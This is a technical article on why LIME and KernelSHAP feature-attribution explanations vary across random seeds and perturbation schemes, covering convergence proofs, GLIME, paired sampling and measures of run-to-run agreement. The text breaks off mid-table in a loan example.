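# Reproducibility of local surrogate explanations across random seeds and perturbation schemes

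## How a local surrogate explanation is made

A local surrogate explanation is an account of one decision by a machine-learning classifier, such as the removal of a comment or the denial of a loan. To make one, an analyst alters the input many times, records the classifier's output for each altered version and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The simple model is a surrogate because it stands in for the classifier, and local because it does so only around that input. Its coefficients, called attributions, form the explanation. Each expresses how far one feature of the input, such as a word, pushed the classifier's score up or down. The analyst needs only query access, which is the ability to send the classifier chosen inputs and read its outputs, and not access to its internal parameters.

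Two methods of this kind are widely used. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which recasts the same kind of regression so that its coefficients are Shapley values, the shares each player receives under a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff. Both methods normally draw their alterations at random and leave a number of settings to the analyst, so two people who explain the same decision of the same classifier can get different explanations.

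### LIME, step by step

As an example, a toy moderation classifier gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. One comment contains the words "stupid", "idiot" and "plan". Its score is 0.1 with neither insult present, 0.7 with only one, and 0.9 with both. The word "plan" has no effect on the score.

LIME first represents the input as a list of features that can each be present or absent. These are the distinct words in a text, or the superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) in an image. A row of ones and zeros, called a mask, then describes any altered version of the input, with 1 for a feature that is kept and 0 for one that is removed. LIME uses masks so that people can understand the explanation, though the classifier itself may work on a different representation, such as word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words).

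The next step is to draw the altered versions, called perturbations. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software does this for a document. The software chooses how many distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then chooses the words at random. It removes every occurrence of each chosen word. By default it repeats this 5,000 times, sends every shortened document to the classifier and records the probability that the classifier gives to the class in question. These queries take most of the computing time. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 perturbations, and around ten minutes for one prediction of Google's Inception image network.

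LIME then weights each answer by how close the perturbation is to the original. For text, closeness depends only on the share of distinct words removed. For a three-word comment at the default setting, the formula in Mardaoui and Garreau gives a weight of about 0.76 to a perturbation missing one word, about 0.24 to one missing two, and about 0.0003 to the empty comment, which therefore has almost no effect on the fit.

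The last step is a weighted least-squares regression. With an intercept written out, LIME looks for the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_x(z_i)\,\Big(f(z_i) - w_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z'_{ij}\Big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

while allowing at most $K$ of the coefficients $w_1,\dots,w_d$ to differ from zero. Here:

- $x$ is the original input, $d$ the number of its features and $n$ the number of perturbations;
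- $z_i$ is the $i$-th perturbation in the form that the classifier receives, and $z'_{ij}$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present in it and 0 if not;
- $f(z_i)$ is the classifier's score for that perturbation;
- $w_0$ is the intercept and $w_j$ the attribution of feature $j$;
- $\pi_x(z_i)$ is the weight of the perturbation, $D$ a measure of distance (cosine distance for text), and $\sigma$ the kernel width, which decides how fast a perturbation loses weight as it moves away from $x$.

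The limit $K$ keeps the explanation readable, since nobody can take in hundreds of weighted words. Finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them approximately with a lasso, a regression whose penalty on large coefficients sets many of them to zero. They then fit the coefficients of the chosen features by ordinary least squares. Both the choice of features and their coefficients depend on the random draw.

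Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's outputs on the perturbations. The minimum value of the sum above is one measure of it, with smaller values meaning higher fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing the user such an estimate next to the explanation, because a linear model may fit badly even close to the input if the classifier is strongly non-linear there.

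The toy comment has only eight possible masks, so no sampling is necessary. Suppose the analyst uses all eight, weights them equally and keeps all three words in the model.

| "stupid" | "idiot" | "plan" | Classifier's score | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
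| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Because every combination occurs exactly once, the least-squares coefficient of a word is the average score with the word minus the average score without it. For "stupid", the four scores with the word average 0.8 and the four without it average 0.4, so its attribution is 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.4 for "idiot". For "plan", both averages are 0.6, so its attribution is zero. The intercept is 0.2.

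These attributions are exact in the sense that they involve no random draws, but the surrogate's output still differs from the classifier's by 0.1 on every row. The classifier responds less to a second insult than to a first (0.2 against 0.6). The surrogate can only add separate contributions, so it cannot represent this difference and instead gives each insult the average of the two effects.

### KernelSHAP

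For the original comment, the surrogate in the table gives 1.0, but the classifier gave 0.9. This mismatch is awkward, and nothing in LIME's method prevents it. Lundberg and Lee trace it to LIME's weights and penalty, which its designers chose by rule of thumb. They asked which weights would guarantee that the parts of the explanation add up to the classifier's output, while also meeting two other conditions. Missingness gives no credit to a feature that is absent from the input. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Only one set of attributions, the Shapley values, meets all three conditions.

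A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. In the toy comment, "stupid" contributes 0.6 when added before "idiot" and 0.2 when added after. Each case accounts for half of the orders, so the Shapley value of "stupid" is 0.4.

KernelSHAP gets the same numbers from a regression over subsets of features. In the form that Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, give it, the method minimises

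$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} \mu(S)\,\Big(\phi_0 + \sum_{j\in S}\phi_j - v(S)\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

subject to two constraints, $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and $\phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j = v(\{1,\dots,d\})$. The letter $S$ stands for the subset of features that are present and $|S|$ for their number, $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, and $\mu(S)$ is the weight of the subset. The quantity $v(S)$ is the classifier's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others take values from background data, a set of reference examples. With no features present, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average output over the background data, or the baseline. With all of them present, $v$ is the score of the input itself. Put together, the two constraints state that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline, a property that Lundberg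 and Lee call local accuracy.

The weights are very different from LIME's. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features has weight 0.1, and a subset of five has about 0.0014, one-seventieth as much. Nearly empty inputs get as much weight as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives nearly empty inputs almost no weight.

In the toy comment, absent words are deleted, so the baseline is 0.1, and all six intermediate subsets have a weight of one third. Like the unweighted fit, the regression gives 0.4 for each insult and zero for "plan", but its intercept is now 0.1. The intercept and coefficients sum to 0.9, the classifier's score. However, the surrogate fits the intermediate subsets less well, giving 0.5 to a comment with one insult where the classifier gives 0.7.

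An exact solution needs all $2^d$ subsets, which is eight for three words but more than a million for twenty. In practice, KernelSHAP samples subsets with probabilities proportional to $\mu(S)$ and solves the regression on the sample, keeping both constraints. As long as the background data stay the same, a different sample can therefore change how credit is divided among the features but not the total.

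*Nothing Else Matters* (2016) proposes Anchors, a related rule-based method. It replaces attributions with a short condition, such as "the comment contains 'idiot'", under which the classifier's label stays the same for nearly all perturbations.

### What can differ between two explanations

Suppose a platform explains the removal of the toy comment on Monday, someone explains it again on Friday, and the two lists of attributions differ. The difference has three possible causes.

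The sampling seed is the number that starts the random generator and so determines which perturbations the program draws. Researchers have found that changing the seed can change LIME's explanation, although Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" on the ground that distant perturbations carry little weight. In Gruber's *LIME and Sampling*, two runs that differ only in their seed give nearly the same line for one smooth function but quite different lines for a wave-shaped one.

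The perturbation scheme is the full recipe for the alterations: which features change, what replaces them, and how the program samples and weights the altered versions. A method's name does not settle the scheme. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out an absent superpixel, while Lundberg and Lee describe the same method as replacing it with an average of neighbouring pixels. For tables, according to Gruber, the original idea was to perturb the real data and stay close to their distribution. The R and Python packages instead estimate each column's distribution and sample from it separately, which loses the correlations between columns. The kernel width is also easy to get wrong. Mardaoui and Garreau write the kernel with $2\nu^2$ in place of $\sigma^2$, and the text software multiplies the distance by 100, so its default of 25 corresponds to $\nu = 0.25$ in their formula. An analyst who copied a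 value from one notation to the other without converting it would run a different scheme. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) warn more generally that a method's theoretical properties can be lost in its implementation, and they want documentation to state whether it describes the theory or the implementation.

The classifier may also have changed. If an update between Monday and Friday raised the score for "idiot" alone from 0.7 to 0.9 and left the other scores unchanged, the exact attributions in the toy case would change from 0.4 for each word to 0.3 for "stupid" and 0.5 for "idiot". Each explanation would be correct for the version of the classifier it was computed from.

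Two lists of attributions can differ because different choices went into them, even when the classifier is the same, and someone who sees only the lists cannot tell whether that is the reason. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, states that two methods' disagreement over a prediction is informative about the model only to the extent that they share the choices behind their attributions. It also holds that no attribution method is free of such choices. Even Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result applies only once the analyst has fixed what an absent feature means.

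### Repeatability, reproducibility and the limit explanation

Repeatability is agreement between runs that differ only in the sampling seed. Reproducibility is agreement between the explanations that different parties obtain, possibly with different seeds, code or schemes. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), makes a similar distinction for published research, where repeatability means that researchers can repeat their own computation and reproducibility means that an independent group can obtain the same result. ACM later swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication", and under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, a reproduced result is one that a different team obtains with the same experimental setup. For explanations, the wider sense of reproducibility, which allows different setups, is more useful because an outsider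 may not know the provider's setup.

The limit explanation is the set of attributions that a given method and perturbation scheme approach as the number of perturbations grows without bound. For a scheme that draws the toy comment's eight masks with equal probability and weights them equally, the limit explanation is 0.4, 0.4 and 0. LIME's default text scheme draws masks with unequal probabilities and weights them unequally, so its limit for the same comment may differ.

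Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients for text have a limit, leaving aside the step that selects $K$ features. If the classifier's output is bounded, the coefficients concentrate with high probability around a fixed vector that depends only on the classifier, the document and the method's settings. They also derive a formula for this vector, which closely matched the results of 100 default runs for a linear classifier and a document of 29 distinct words. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a later analysis of LIME on a classifier with an attention mechanism, calls these values "limit coefficients". Covert and Lee show that KernelSHAP's sampled estimates converge to the Shapley values.

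Two runs that use the same perturbation scheme but different seeds converge to the same explanation as the number of perturbations grows, so more perturbations can fix poor repeatability, at least in principle. Runs with different schemes usually converge to different explanations. Poor reproducibility may therefore persist, however many perturbations are used, until the parties agree on a scheme.

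### Why recurrence matters, and why it is not enough

People act on the explanations they receive. The author of a removed comment, for example, may want to know which word to take out, and a list that ranks "idiot" first in one run and another word first in the next doesn't help. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, call stability the most important property of any explanation technique, meaning that repeated runs under the same conditions should ideally give the same result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had earlier objected that people use LIME to decide whether to trust a classifier, although it is not obvious that the explanation itself deserves trust.

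An auditor has a further reason to care, because the party that supplies an explanation may have an interest in what it shows. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that turns down a loan. The applicant could use an honest explanation to prove discrimination in court, so the bank benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest. The paper points out that many explanation algorithms are not deterministic and have many adjustable parameters, which a dishonest provider can set to make a discriminatory decision look harmless. A provider could exploit the seed in a similar way. If attributions vary from run to run, the provider can rerun the program until an innocuous list appears and publish that one. An auditor who gets a different list can't use it to prove manipulation, since an honest provider's list might have differed too.

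An explanation that does not recur is weak evidence, but recurrence alone does not make an explanation strong evidence. Anyone who fixes the seed and keeps the code gets identical attributions every time, however far they are from the limit explanation. A provider can also repeat explanations perfectly while computing them on a different model from the one that makes the decisions, a tactic Yadav and colleagues discuss. The features may also be unsuited to the question, which rerunning the program cannot fix. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned images as retro, whose behaviour no list of present and absent superpixels can explain.

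The toy classifier shows the same problem without any dishonesty or bad luck. Because the two insults are interchangeable, each one's exact attribution in the unweighted fit is half the difference between the score with both (0.9) and the score with neither (0.1). The score for a single insult does not affect the result. A second classifier that gives 0.1 to a comment with one insult, and 0.9 only when both are present, would therefore have the same attributions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and every exact computation would reproduce them. Yet if the platform removes comments that score above 0.5, deleting one insult would keep the comment up only under the second classifier. The surrogate's error on every mask is 0.2 for the second classifier and 0.1 for the first, but someone who receives only the attributions cannot see this difference in fidelity.

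## Why a new seed gives a different explanation

A new sampling seed changes only which perturbations enter the regression. If the classifier is deterministic, explanations vary between runs because the analyst fits a simple model to a small random sample of the possible perturbations. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review, reports random sampling as one of three sources of uncertainty in LIME, along with how near the perturbations are to the input and how the explained model varies across data points. Drawing more perturbations reduces only the sampling error.

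### The error of a regression on a random sample

Suppose an analyst explains the toy comment by keeping each of its three words with probability one half and weighting all perturbations equally. The limit explanation is the exact one from the earlier table, 0.4 for each insult and 0 for "plan". Its surrogate differs from the classifier's score by 0.1 on every mask. These errors, called residuals, cause the seed noise.

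As the number of perturbations grows, the attribution of "stupid" approaches 0.4, the average of the word's effect when "idiot" is present (0.2) and when it is absent (0.6). In a random sample of 100 perturbations, "idiot" might remain in 55, and the attribution of "stupid" would be about 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.38. With another seed, "idiot" might remain in 45, and the attribution would be about 0.42.

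In general, for a large sample under this scheme, the fitted attribution $\hat w_j$ differs from its limit $w_j$ by approximately

$$\hat w_j - w_j \approx \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ij}\,r_i .$$

Here $r_i$ is the residual of perturbation $i$ (the classifier's score minus the limit surrogate's output), and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if word $j$ is present and −1 if it is not. The products $s_{ij}r_i$ average zero over all masks, because otherwise a different coefficient would fit better. Their average over $n$ random masks typically differs from zero by $r_{\text{rms}}/\sqrt{n}$, where $r_{\text{rms}}$ is the root-mean-square residual. The standard error of an attribution is therefore $2r_{\text{rms}}/\sqrt{n}$. In the toy case every residual has magnitude 0.1, so the standard error is $0.2/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.02 at $n=100$ and about 0.006 at $n=1{,}000$. Halving the standard error takes four times as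 many perturbations.

If the classifier just added up separate contributions from the words, the residuals would be zero, and any sample with enough different masks would give the same attributions. Seed noise is therefore a sign that the surrogate fits the classifier poorly. The second toy classifier, which gives a high score only when both insults are present, has the same limit attributions as the first but twice the residuals, and so twice the standard error. An analyst who reran both explanations with several seeds could tell the classifiers apart by how much the attributions varied.

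The error also gives nonzero attributions to words that don't affect the model's output. In a run with 100 perturbations, the attribution for "plan" is typically about 0.02 above or below zero.

### Tied words never settle into an order

Swapping the two insults changes neither the classifier's scores nor the probability of any sample, so each is equally likely to rank first, whatever the value of $n$. By the calculation above, "stupid" gets about 0.6 minus 0.4 times the share of perturbations that contain "idiot", and "idiot" gets about 0.6 minus 0.4 times the share that contain "stupid". The insult that happens to appear in more perturbations therefore ranks first. Apart from rare exact ties, two runs give different orders half the time, even when their values match to three decimal places.

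Near-ties behave much like exact ties until the sample is large. Suppose the classifier changed slightly, so that the limit attributions were 0.405 for "stupid" and 0.395 for "idiot" with the same residuals.

| Perturbations | Standard error of one attribution | Exact tie: chance that "idiot" ranks first | Gap of 0.01: chance that "idiot" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 50% | 36% |
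| 1,000 | 0.006 | 50% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 50% | 0.02% |

The number of perturbations needed to rank two features reliably grows with the inverse square of the gap between their attributions, so a gap of 0.001 would need a hundred times as many as a gap of 0.01. A ranked list omits both the gap and the uncertainty. Printing the attributions with their standard errors would at least show readers that the order of the top two features is uncertain.

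### Short lists magnify small differences

LIME reports only $K$ features, so a tiny numerical difference between runs can change which features appear in the explanation. With $K=1$ in the toy case, one run returns "stupid: 0.4" and the next returns "idiot: 0.4", even though their full sets of attributions differ by only about 0.01 at $n=1{,}000$. The same happens for any $K$ if the features ranked $K$ and $K+1$ have attributions of similar size.

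Feature selection also makes the attributions of the selected features noisier. When LIME refits the regression without the dropped features, their contribution becomes part of the residual. When the refit contains only "stupid", the effect of "idiot" is unexplained, so the root-mean-square residual rises from 0.1 to about 0.22 and the standard error of the remaining attribution more than doubles, to about $0.45/\sqrt{n}$.

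S-LIME addresses this problem by testing whether the sample is large enough, although no sample is large enough when there is an exact tie. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, counts stability among the main issues those variants try to resolve.

### Very small weights in LIME

So far every perturbation has had the same weight, but LIME's kernel gives distant ones less. The software also adds a ridge penalty, $\lambda\sum_{j} w_j^2$, to the weighted sum of squared errors to discourage large coefficients, with $\lambda=1$ by default. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) argue in *GLIME* that the kernel weights can be so small that the penalty determines the result.

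LIME for images perturbs an image by keeping each superpixel with probability one half. If a perturbation $z'$ has weight $\pi(z')=\exp(-k/\sigma^2)$, where $k$ is the number of superpixels removed, then at a kernel width of $\sigma=0.25$, removing a single superpixel gives a weight of $e^{-16}$, or about $10^{-7}$. In an image with 20 superpixels, most perturbations lack about half of them and have a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Only about two in 100,000 lack one superpixel or none. The squared errors therefore contribute almost nothing to the sum, so the penalty dominates and the minimum has all coefficients close to zero.

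The same imbalance explains why such near-zero attributions change with the seed. When the penalty dominates, and leaving out the intercept, the solution is approximately

$$w_j\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(z'_i)\,z'_{ij}\,f(z_i),$$

and the nearest perturbation in the sample outweighs all the others. Among 1,000 draws with 20 superpixels, the nearest one most often lacks three, which gives it a weight of about $10^{-21}$. The superpixels missing from it fall to the bottom of the ranking. With another seed, the nearest perturbation lacks different superpixels. The software still sorts these minute numbers and highlights the largest, so the picture looks like any other explanation.

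#### The GLIME remedy

Tan and colleagues move the weights out of the regression and into the sampling. If $P$ is the original distribution of the masks, they draw from

$$\tilde P(z')\propto\pi(z')\,P(z')$$

and give every draw the same weight. For LIME's image scheme, this amounts to keeping each superpixel independently with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. They call the result GLIME-Binomial. It approaches the same limit explanation as LIME, since the penalty's share of the sum shrinks as the sample grows, but it does not spend its queries on perturbations that hardly count. A second version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of removing superpixels. It is a different perturbation scheme, so its limit explanation can differ from LIME's.

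To test these versions, Tan and colleagues picked one image from each of 100 ImageNet classes and explained the predictions of two image classifiers, ResNet18 and a small Swin Transformer, with ten seeds per image. They compared the 20 highest-ranked superpixels from each pair of runs by the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. At a width of 0.25, LIME's index was only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 perturbations. This is not far above chance, since two random lists of 20 from an image with 40 superpixels would share ten on average, for an index of about 0.33. Both GLIME versions gave stable lists with 200 to 400 perturbations. In one example with two seeds and 16,384 perturbations, the index was 0.38 for LIME, 1.00 for GLIME-Binomial and 0.95 for GLIME-Gauss. GLIME-Binomial was also more stable than LIME on 100 film reviews.

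They also switched off the weights and the penalty separately. Setting all weights to 1 made LIME clearly more stable at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, while removing the penalty helped only a little. When almost all weights are near zero, the regression has too little usable data to determine the coefficients, with or without the penalty, so the small weights look like the more basic cause. At widths of 1 and 5, neither change made much difference.

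#### How far the GLIME results go

GLIME-Binomial's near-perfect agreement at a width of 0.25 may simply reflect a lack of variation in its samples. At that width, the published formula removes a given superpixel about once in nine million draws, so with 20 superpixels, only about two perturbations in a million would differ from the original image. Several hundred samples would almost certainly all be copies of the original, which cannot show which superpixels matter. If the code follows the formula, two runs could agree because both return equal coefficients and break the ties in the same way.

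Other figures in the paper fit this reading. With 1,024 perturbations, the index for GLIME-Binomial falls from 0.998 at a width of 0.25 to 0.772 at 0.5, 0.725 at 1 and 0.661 at 5, whereas LIME becomes more stable as the width grows. The advantage over LIME at 0.5 is better evidence for the remedy, because at that width about 30% of the draws for a 20-superpixel image would be altered.

The theory in the paper supports a weaker claim than its wording suggests. To bring the attributions within a distance $\epsilon$ of their limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough for the number of perturbations to be of the order of

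$$\epsilon^{-2}d^{9}\,2^{8d}e^{8/\sigma^2}\log(4d/\delta)\ \text{for LIME},\qquad \epsilon^{-2}d^{5}e^{4/\sigma^2}\log(4d/\delta)\ \text{for GLIME-Binomial}.$$

Tan and colleagues conclude from this comparison that LIME needs exponentially more perturbations. But both expressions give sample sizes that are sufficient, and a method may need far fewer. At a width of 0.25 with 20 superpixels, even the expression for GLIME-Binomial exceeds $10^{34}$, so this guarantee does not explain the stability measured at a few hundred perturbations.

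The tiny weights are not universal either. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the image software's default as a cosine distance with a width of 0.25 in their notation. Under that kernel, a perturbation missing half of its superpixels has a weight of about 0.5, and no weight falls below 0.0003. They also treat the penalty as negligible, because the default of 1,000 perturbations far exceeds the roughly 100 superpixels in an image. Tan and colleagues explicitly switched the software to the Euclidean distance, which they say Ribeiro and colleagues recommend for images, and kept the width of 0.25. Their warning is sound for that combination, but it does not explain seed noise in every LIME run.

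Under the default kernel, ordinary sampling error can still be large enough to reorder the superpixels in an image explanation. Suppose removing all 100 superpixels lowers a score by 0.9 and the surrogate's residuals are again about 0.1. The average attribution is then 0.009, while the standard error with 1,000 equally weighted perturbations is about 0.006, so many superpixels would have attributions too close together to rank reliably.

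### KernelSHAP's variance and the gain from pairing

KernelSHAP draws subsets in proportion to their weights, the same change that GLIME-Binomial makes to LIME, so little of its sample goes to subsets that barely affect the fit. Its remaining error comes from using a finite sample. Covert and Lee measured this error by explaining one prediction on census income data 250 times. They split the squared error into variance (the scatter of the runs around their mean) and bias (the distance of that mean from the true Shapley values), and found that nearly all of it was variance. Variance is preferable to bias because a larger sample or an average over several runs reduces it, and an analyst can see it by changing the seed.

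It is hard to prove how fast KernelSHAP's variance falls as the sample size $n$ grows, because the random sample enters two interacting parts of the solution. Covert and Lee therefore built a second version that calculates one of these parts exactly, and proved that it is unbiased and that its variance falls in proportion to $1/n$. In their experiments, the original version's variance fell at the same rate, with the variance multiplied by $n$ staying constant as $n$ increased.

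However, the unbiased version is much noisier than the original. Across four datasets, it needed about 24 to 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. This is partly because the original recovers the attributions of a purely additive classifier exactly from any adequate sample, so its noise comes only from the classifier's departures from additivity. The unbiased version has sampling error even when the classifier is additive.

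Covert and Lee's main improvement is to pair each sampled subset with its complement, the features it leaves out. In the toy comment, the complement of "stupid" is "idiot plan". KernelSHAP's exact surrogate gives both subsets 0.5, while the classifier gives both 0.7. The misfit on "stupid" pulls that word's attribution up, and the equal misfit on "idiot plan" pulls up the other two. Since the attributions must sum to a fixed total, an equal pull on all three words has no effect. Every pair in the toy case cancels this way, so any paired sample varied enough to determine the coefficients gives exactly 0.4, 0.4 and 0. Without pairing, the standard error for each insult would be about $0.26/\sqrt{n}$.

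The cancellation is complete for any classifier whose features interact only two at a time. Interactions among three or more features can leave some error, and how much pairing helps then depends on the classifier. Covert and Lee prove that pairing reduces variance, but their proof covers only the unbiased version and requires the classifier's outputs to meet a certain condition. A weaker form of that condition always holds. For the original method, the evidence is experimental. In explanations of 100 predictions per dataset, unpaired KernelSHAP needed 12.7 times as many samples as the paired version on census income, 7.4 times on bank marketing, 13.7 times on German credit and 2.5 times on breast cancer subtypes, or about nine times on average. These counts include both members of each pair, so the gain requires no additional queries.

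The $1/n$ rate also lets an analyst estimate how large a sample must be. Covert and Lee suggest computing attributions on small batches within the main run, measuring their variance and scaling it down to the full sample size. Sampling stops once the largest standard deviation is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attribution. Their forecasts of the required sample size were somewhat high early in a run and became more accurate as it went on. The rule controls the precision of the values but does not guarantee a stable order of the features. Applied to the toy comment without pairing, it would stop after roughly 4,200 draws, when the order of the insults would still be random.

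### Proofs that LIME converges

More perturbations help only if the attributions converge as the number of perturbations grows. Four papers from one line of research establish this convergence for LIME on tabular data, text and images.

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gave the first proof that LIME's attributions converge as the number of perturbations $n$ grows, and it covers tabular data. LIME sorts the values of each column into bins, by default four with equal shares of the data, and the surrogate's feature for a column is 1 if a perturbation falls into the same bin as the input. The proof assumes that the model being explained is linear and that the perturbations follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every column. It also drops the penalty and measures distance on the raw values, whereas the software uses the binned ones. Under these assumptions,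 the attributions approach explicit limits with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The follow-up by the same authors, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), derives explicit limits for the default software and a wider range of models.

Mardaoui and Garreau's result for text applies to any classifier that outputs probabilities, because probabilities are bounded. They leave out feature selection and set the penalty to zero, arguing that the penalty has little effect with 5,000 perturbations and a few dozen distinct words. Garreau and Mardaoui prove the corresponding result for images under the same simplifications.

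| Data | Model covered by the proof | Order of a sufficient sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Tables, first proof | Linear | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| Text | Any bounded model | $d^9e^{10/\nu^2}/\epsilon^2$ |
| Images | Any bounded model | $d^7e^{4/\nu^2}/\epsilon^2$ |

In the table, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, $d$ is the number of distinct words or superpixels, and $\nu$ is the kernel width in these papers' notation. The entries omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the entry for tabular data also omits the dependence on the number of columns. The factor $1/\epsilon^2$ comes from the same square-root law as in the toy example.

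The bounds for text and images are too loose to guide the choice of $n$. At the default width, they would require about $10^{82}$ perturbations for a document with 29 distinct words, but the default 5,000 gave results close to the predicted limit in Mardaoui and Garreau's experiment with a linear model. Garreau and Mardaoui also found a good match in five runs with 1,000 perturbations on an image of a handwritten digit, using a simple detector that responds when certain pixels are lit. Both experiments used models simple enough for an exact prediction. The same number of perturbations may give much noisier attributions when a complex classifier leaves large residuals.

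The limit itself has a simple form when the image kernel is very wide, so that all weights are nearly equal. The attribution of superpixel $j$ then approaches

$$2\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big),$$

which is twice the difference between the average score with the superpixel present and the average score overall. In the toy comment, with words in place of superpixels, this gives 2 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4 for each insult, as before. Both averages are taken over the perturbations, so a different way of replacing a missing superpixel would change the limit.

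The theory covers only the coefficients. Even if they converge, the list of selected features is stable only if the limiting coefficients of the last feature included and the first one left out differ in magnitude.

### What a larger sample cannot fix

A larger sample brings the attributions closer to the limit explanation, even if the scheme's limit is misleading. For example, Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with ten columns, $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$, in which the first two columns matter equally and the others not at all. With a kernel width of 1 and 10,000 perturbations, the attributions clustered around 11.4 for the first column, −4.1 for the second and zero for the rest. When they reduced the width to 0.53, the second column's attribution also dropped to zero.

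The attribution approaches this zero as the number of perturbations grows, so adding more only brings the estimate closer to zero. In this setting, a column's attribution reflects the difference between the weighted average of its values inside the input's bin and the weighted average outside it. The kernel width shifts the centre of the weighted perturbations. If the centre lands exactly in the middle of the bin, the two averages are equal and the column disappears from the explanation, however strongly the model depends on it.

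The other limits depend on the scheme too. For one document, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the attribution of the word "came" was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The follow-up paper on tabular data shows that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the data into regions, as decision trees do. KernelSHAP has no kernel width to tune, but Sarpong and Commey point out that its default of filling in missing features from fixed reference data introduces assumptions about feature independence.

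An analyst can remove seed noise from the values by drawing enough perturbations, but has to justify the perturbation scheme separately. With the width set to 0.53, the second column's estimated influence in the ten-column model would converge to zero across repeated runs as the number of perturbations grows, even though that column does influence the model.

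## How much explanations differ between repeated runs

Published measurements of agreement between repeated LIME runs range from a rank correlation of 0.94 on census data to a score of about 0.2 on text, on a scale where 0 means chance. These studies differ in their data, sample sizes and measures. A measure based only on the order of the features can also miss large changes in the values LIME assigns to them.

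### Measures of agreement

The Jaccard index of the top $k$ features, which Tan and colleagues used for superpixels, measures how far two lists overlap. It does not reflect the order within the top $k$, the size of the attributions or any lower-ranked features. Its chance level depends on $k$ and the total number of features. Two random lists of ten words from a 100-word document share one word on average, for an index of about 0.05, compared with 0.33 for two random lists of 20 superpixels out of 40.

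Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order. If $D_j$ is the difference between the ranks of feature $j$ in two runs and there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{d} D_j^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation between two feature rankings is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Swapping the two least important features lowers it as much as swapping the top two, though few readers would notice a change at the bottom of the ranking.

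Kendall's $W$ compares $m$ runs at once. It equals $(1+(m-1)\bar\rho)/m$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs. Like Spearman's correlation, it ignores the size of the attributions, but its chance level is $1/m$ rather than 0. Two unrelated runs therefore get a $W$ of about 0.5, which can be mistaken for moderate agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha can take the values themselves into account. It is $1-D_o/D_e$. For numerical data, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two runs' attributions for the same feature, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two attributions in the data, whichever feature and run they come from. With many features, this is roughly

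$$\alpha\approx\frac{V_{\text{features}}}{V_{\text{features}}+V_{\text{seed}}},$$

where $V_{\text{features}}$ is the variance of the limit attributions across features and $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance of one feature's attribution across seeds. An alpha of 0.2 means that the seed variance is four times the variance between features. The same amount of seed noise gives a low alpha when all features matter about equally and a high one when a few dominate.

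Suppose two runs explain the same loan denial as follows.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Savings | 0.00 | 0.00 |

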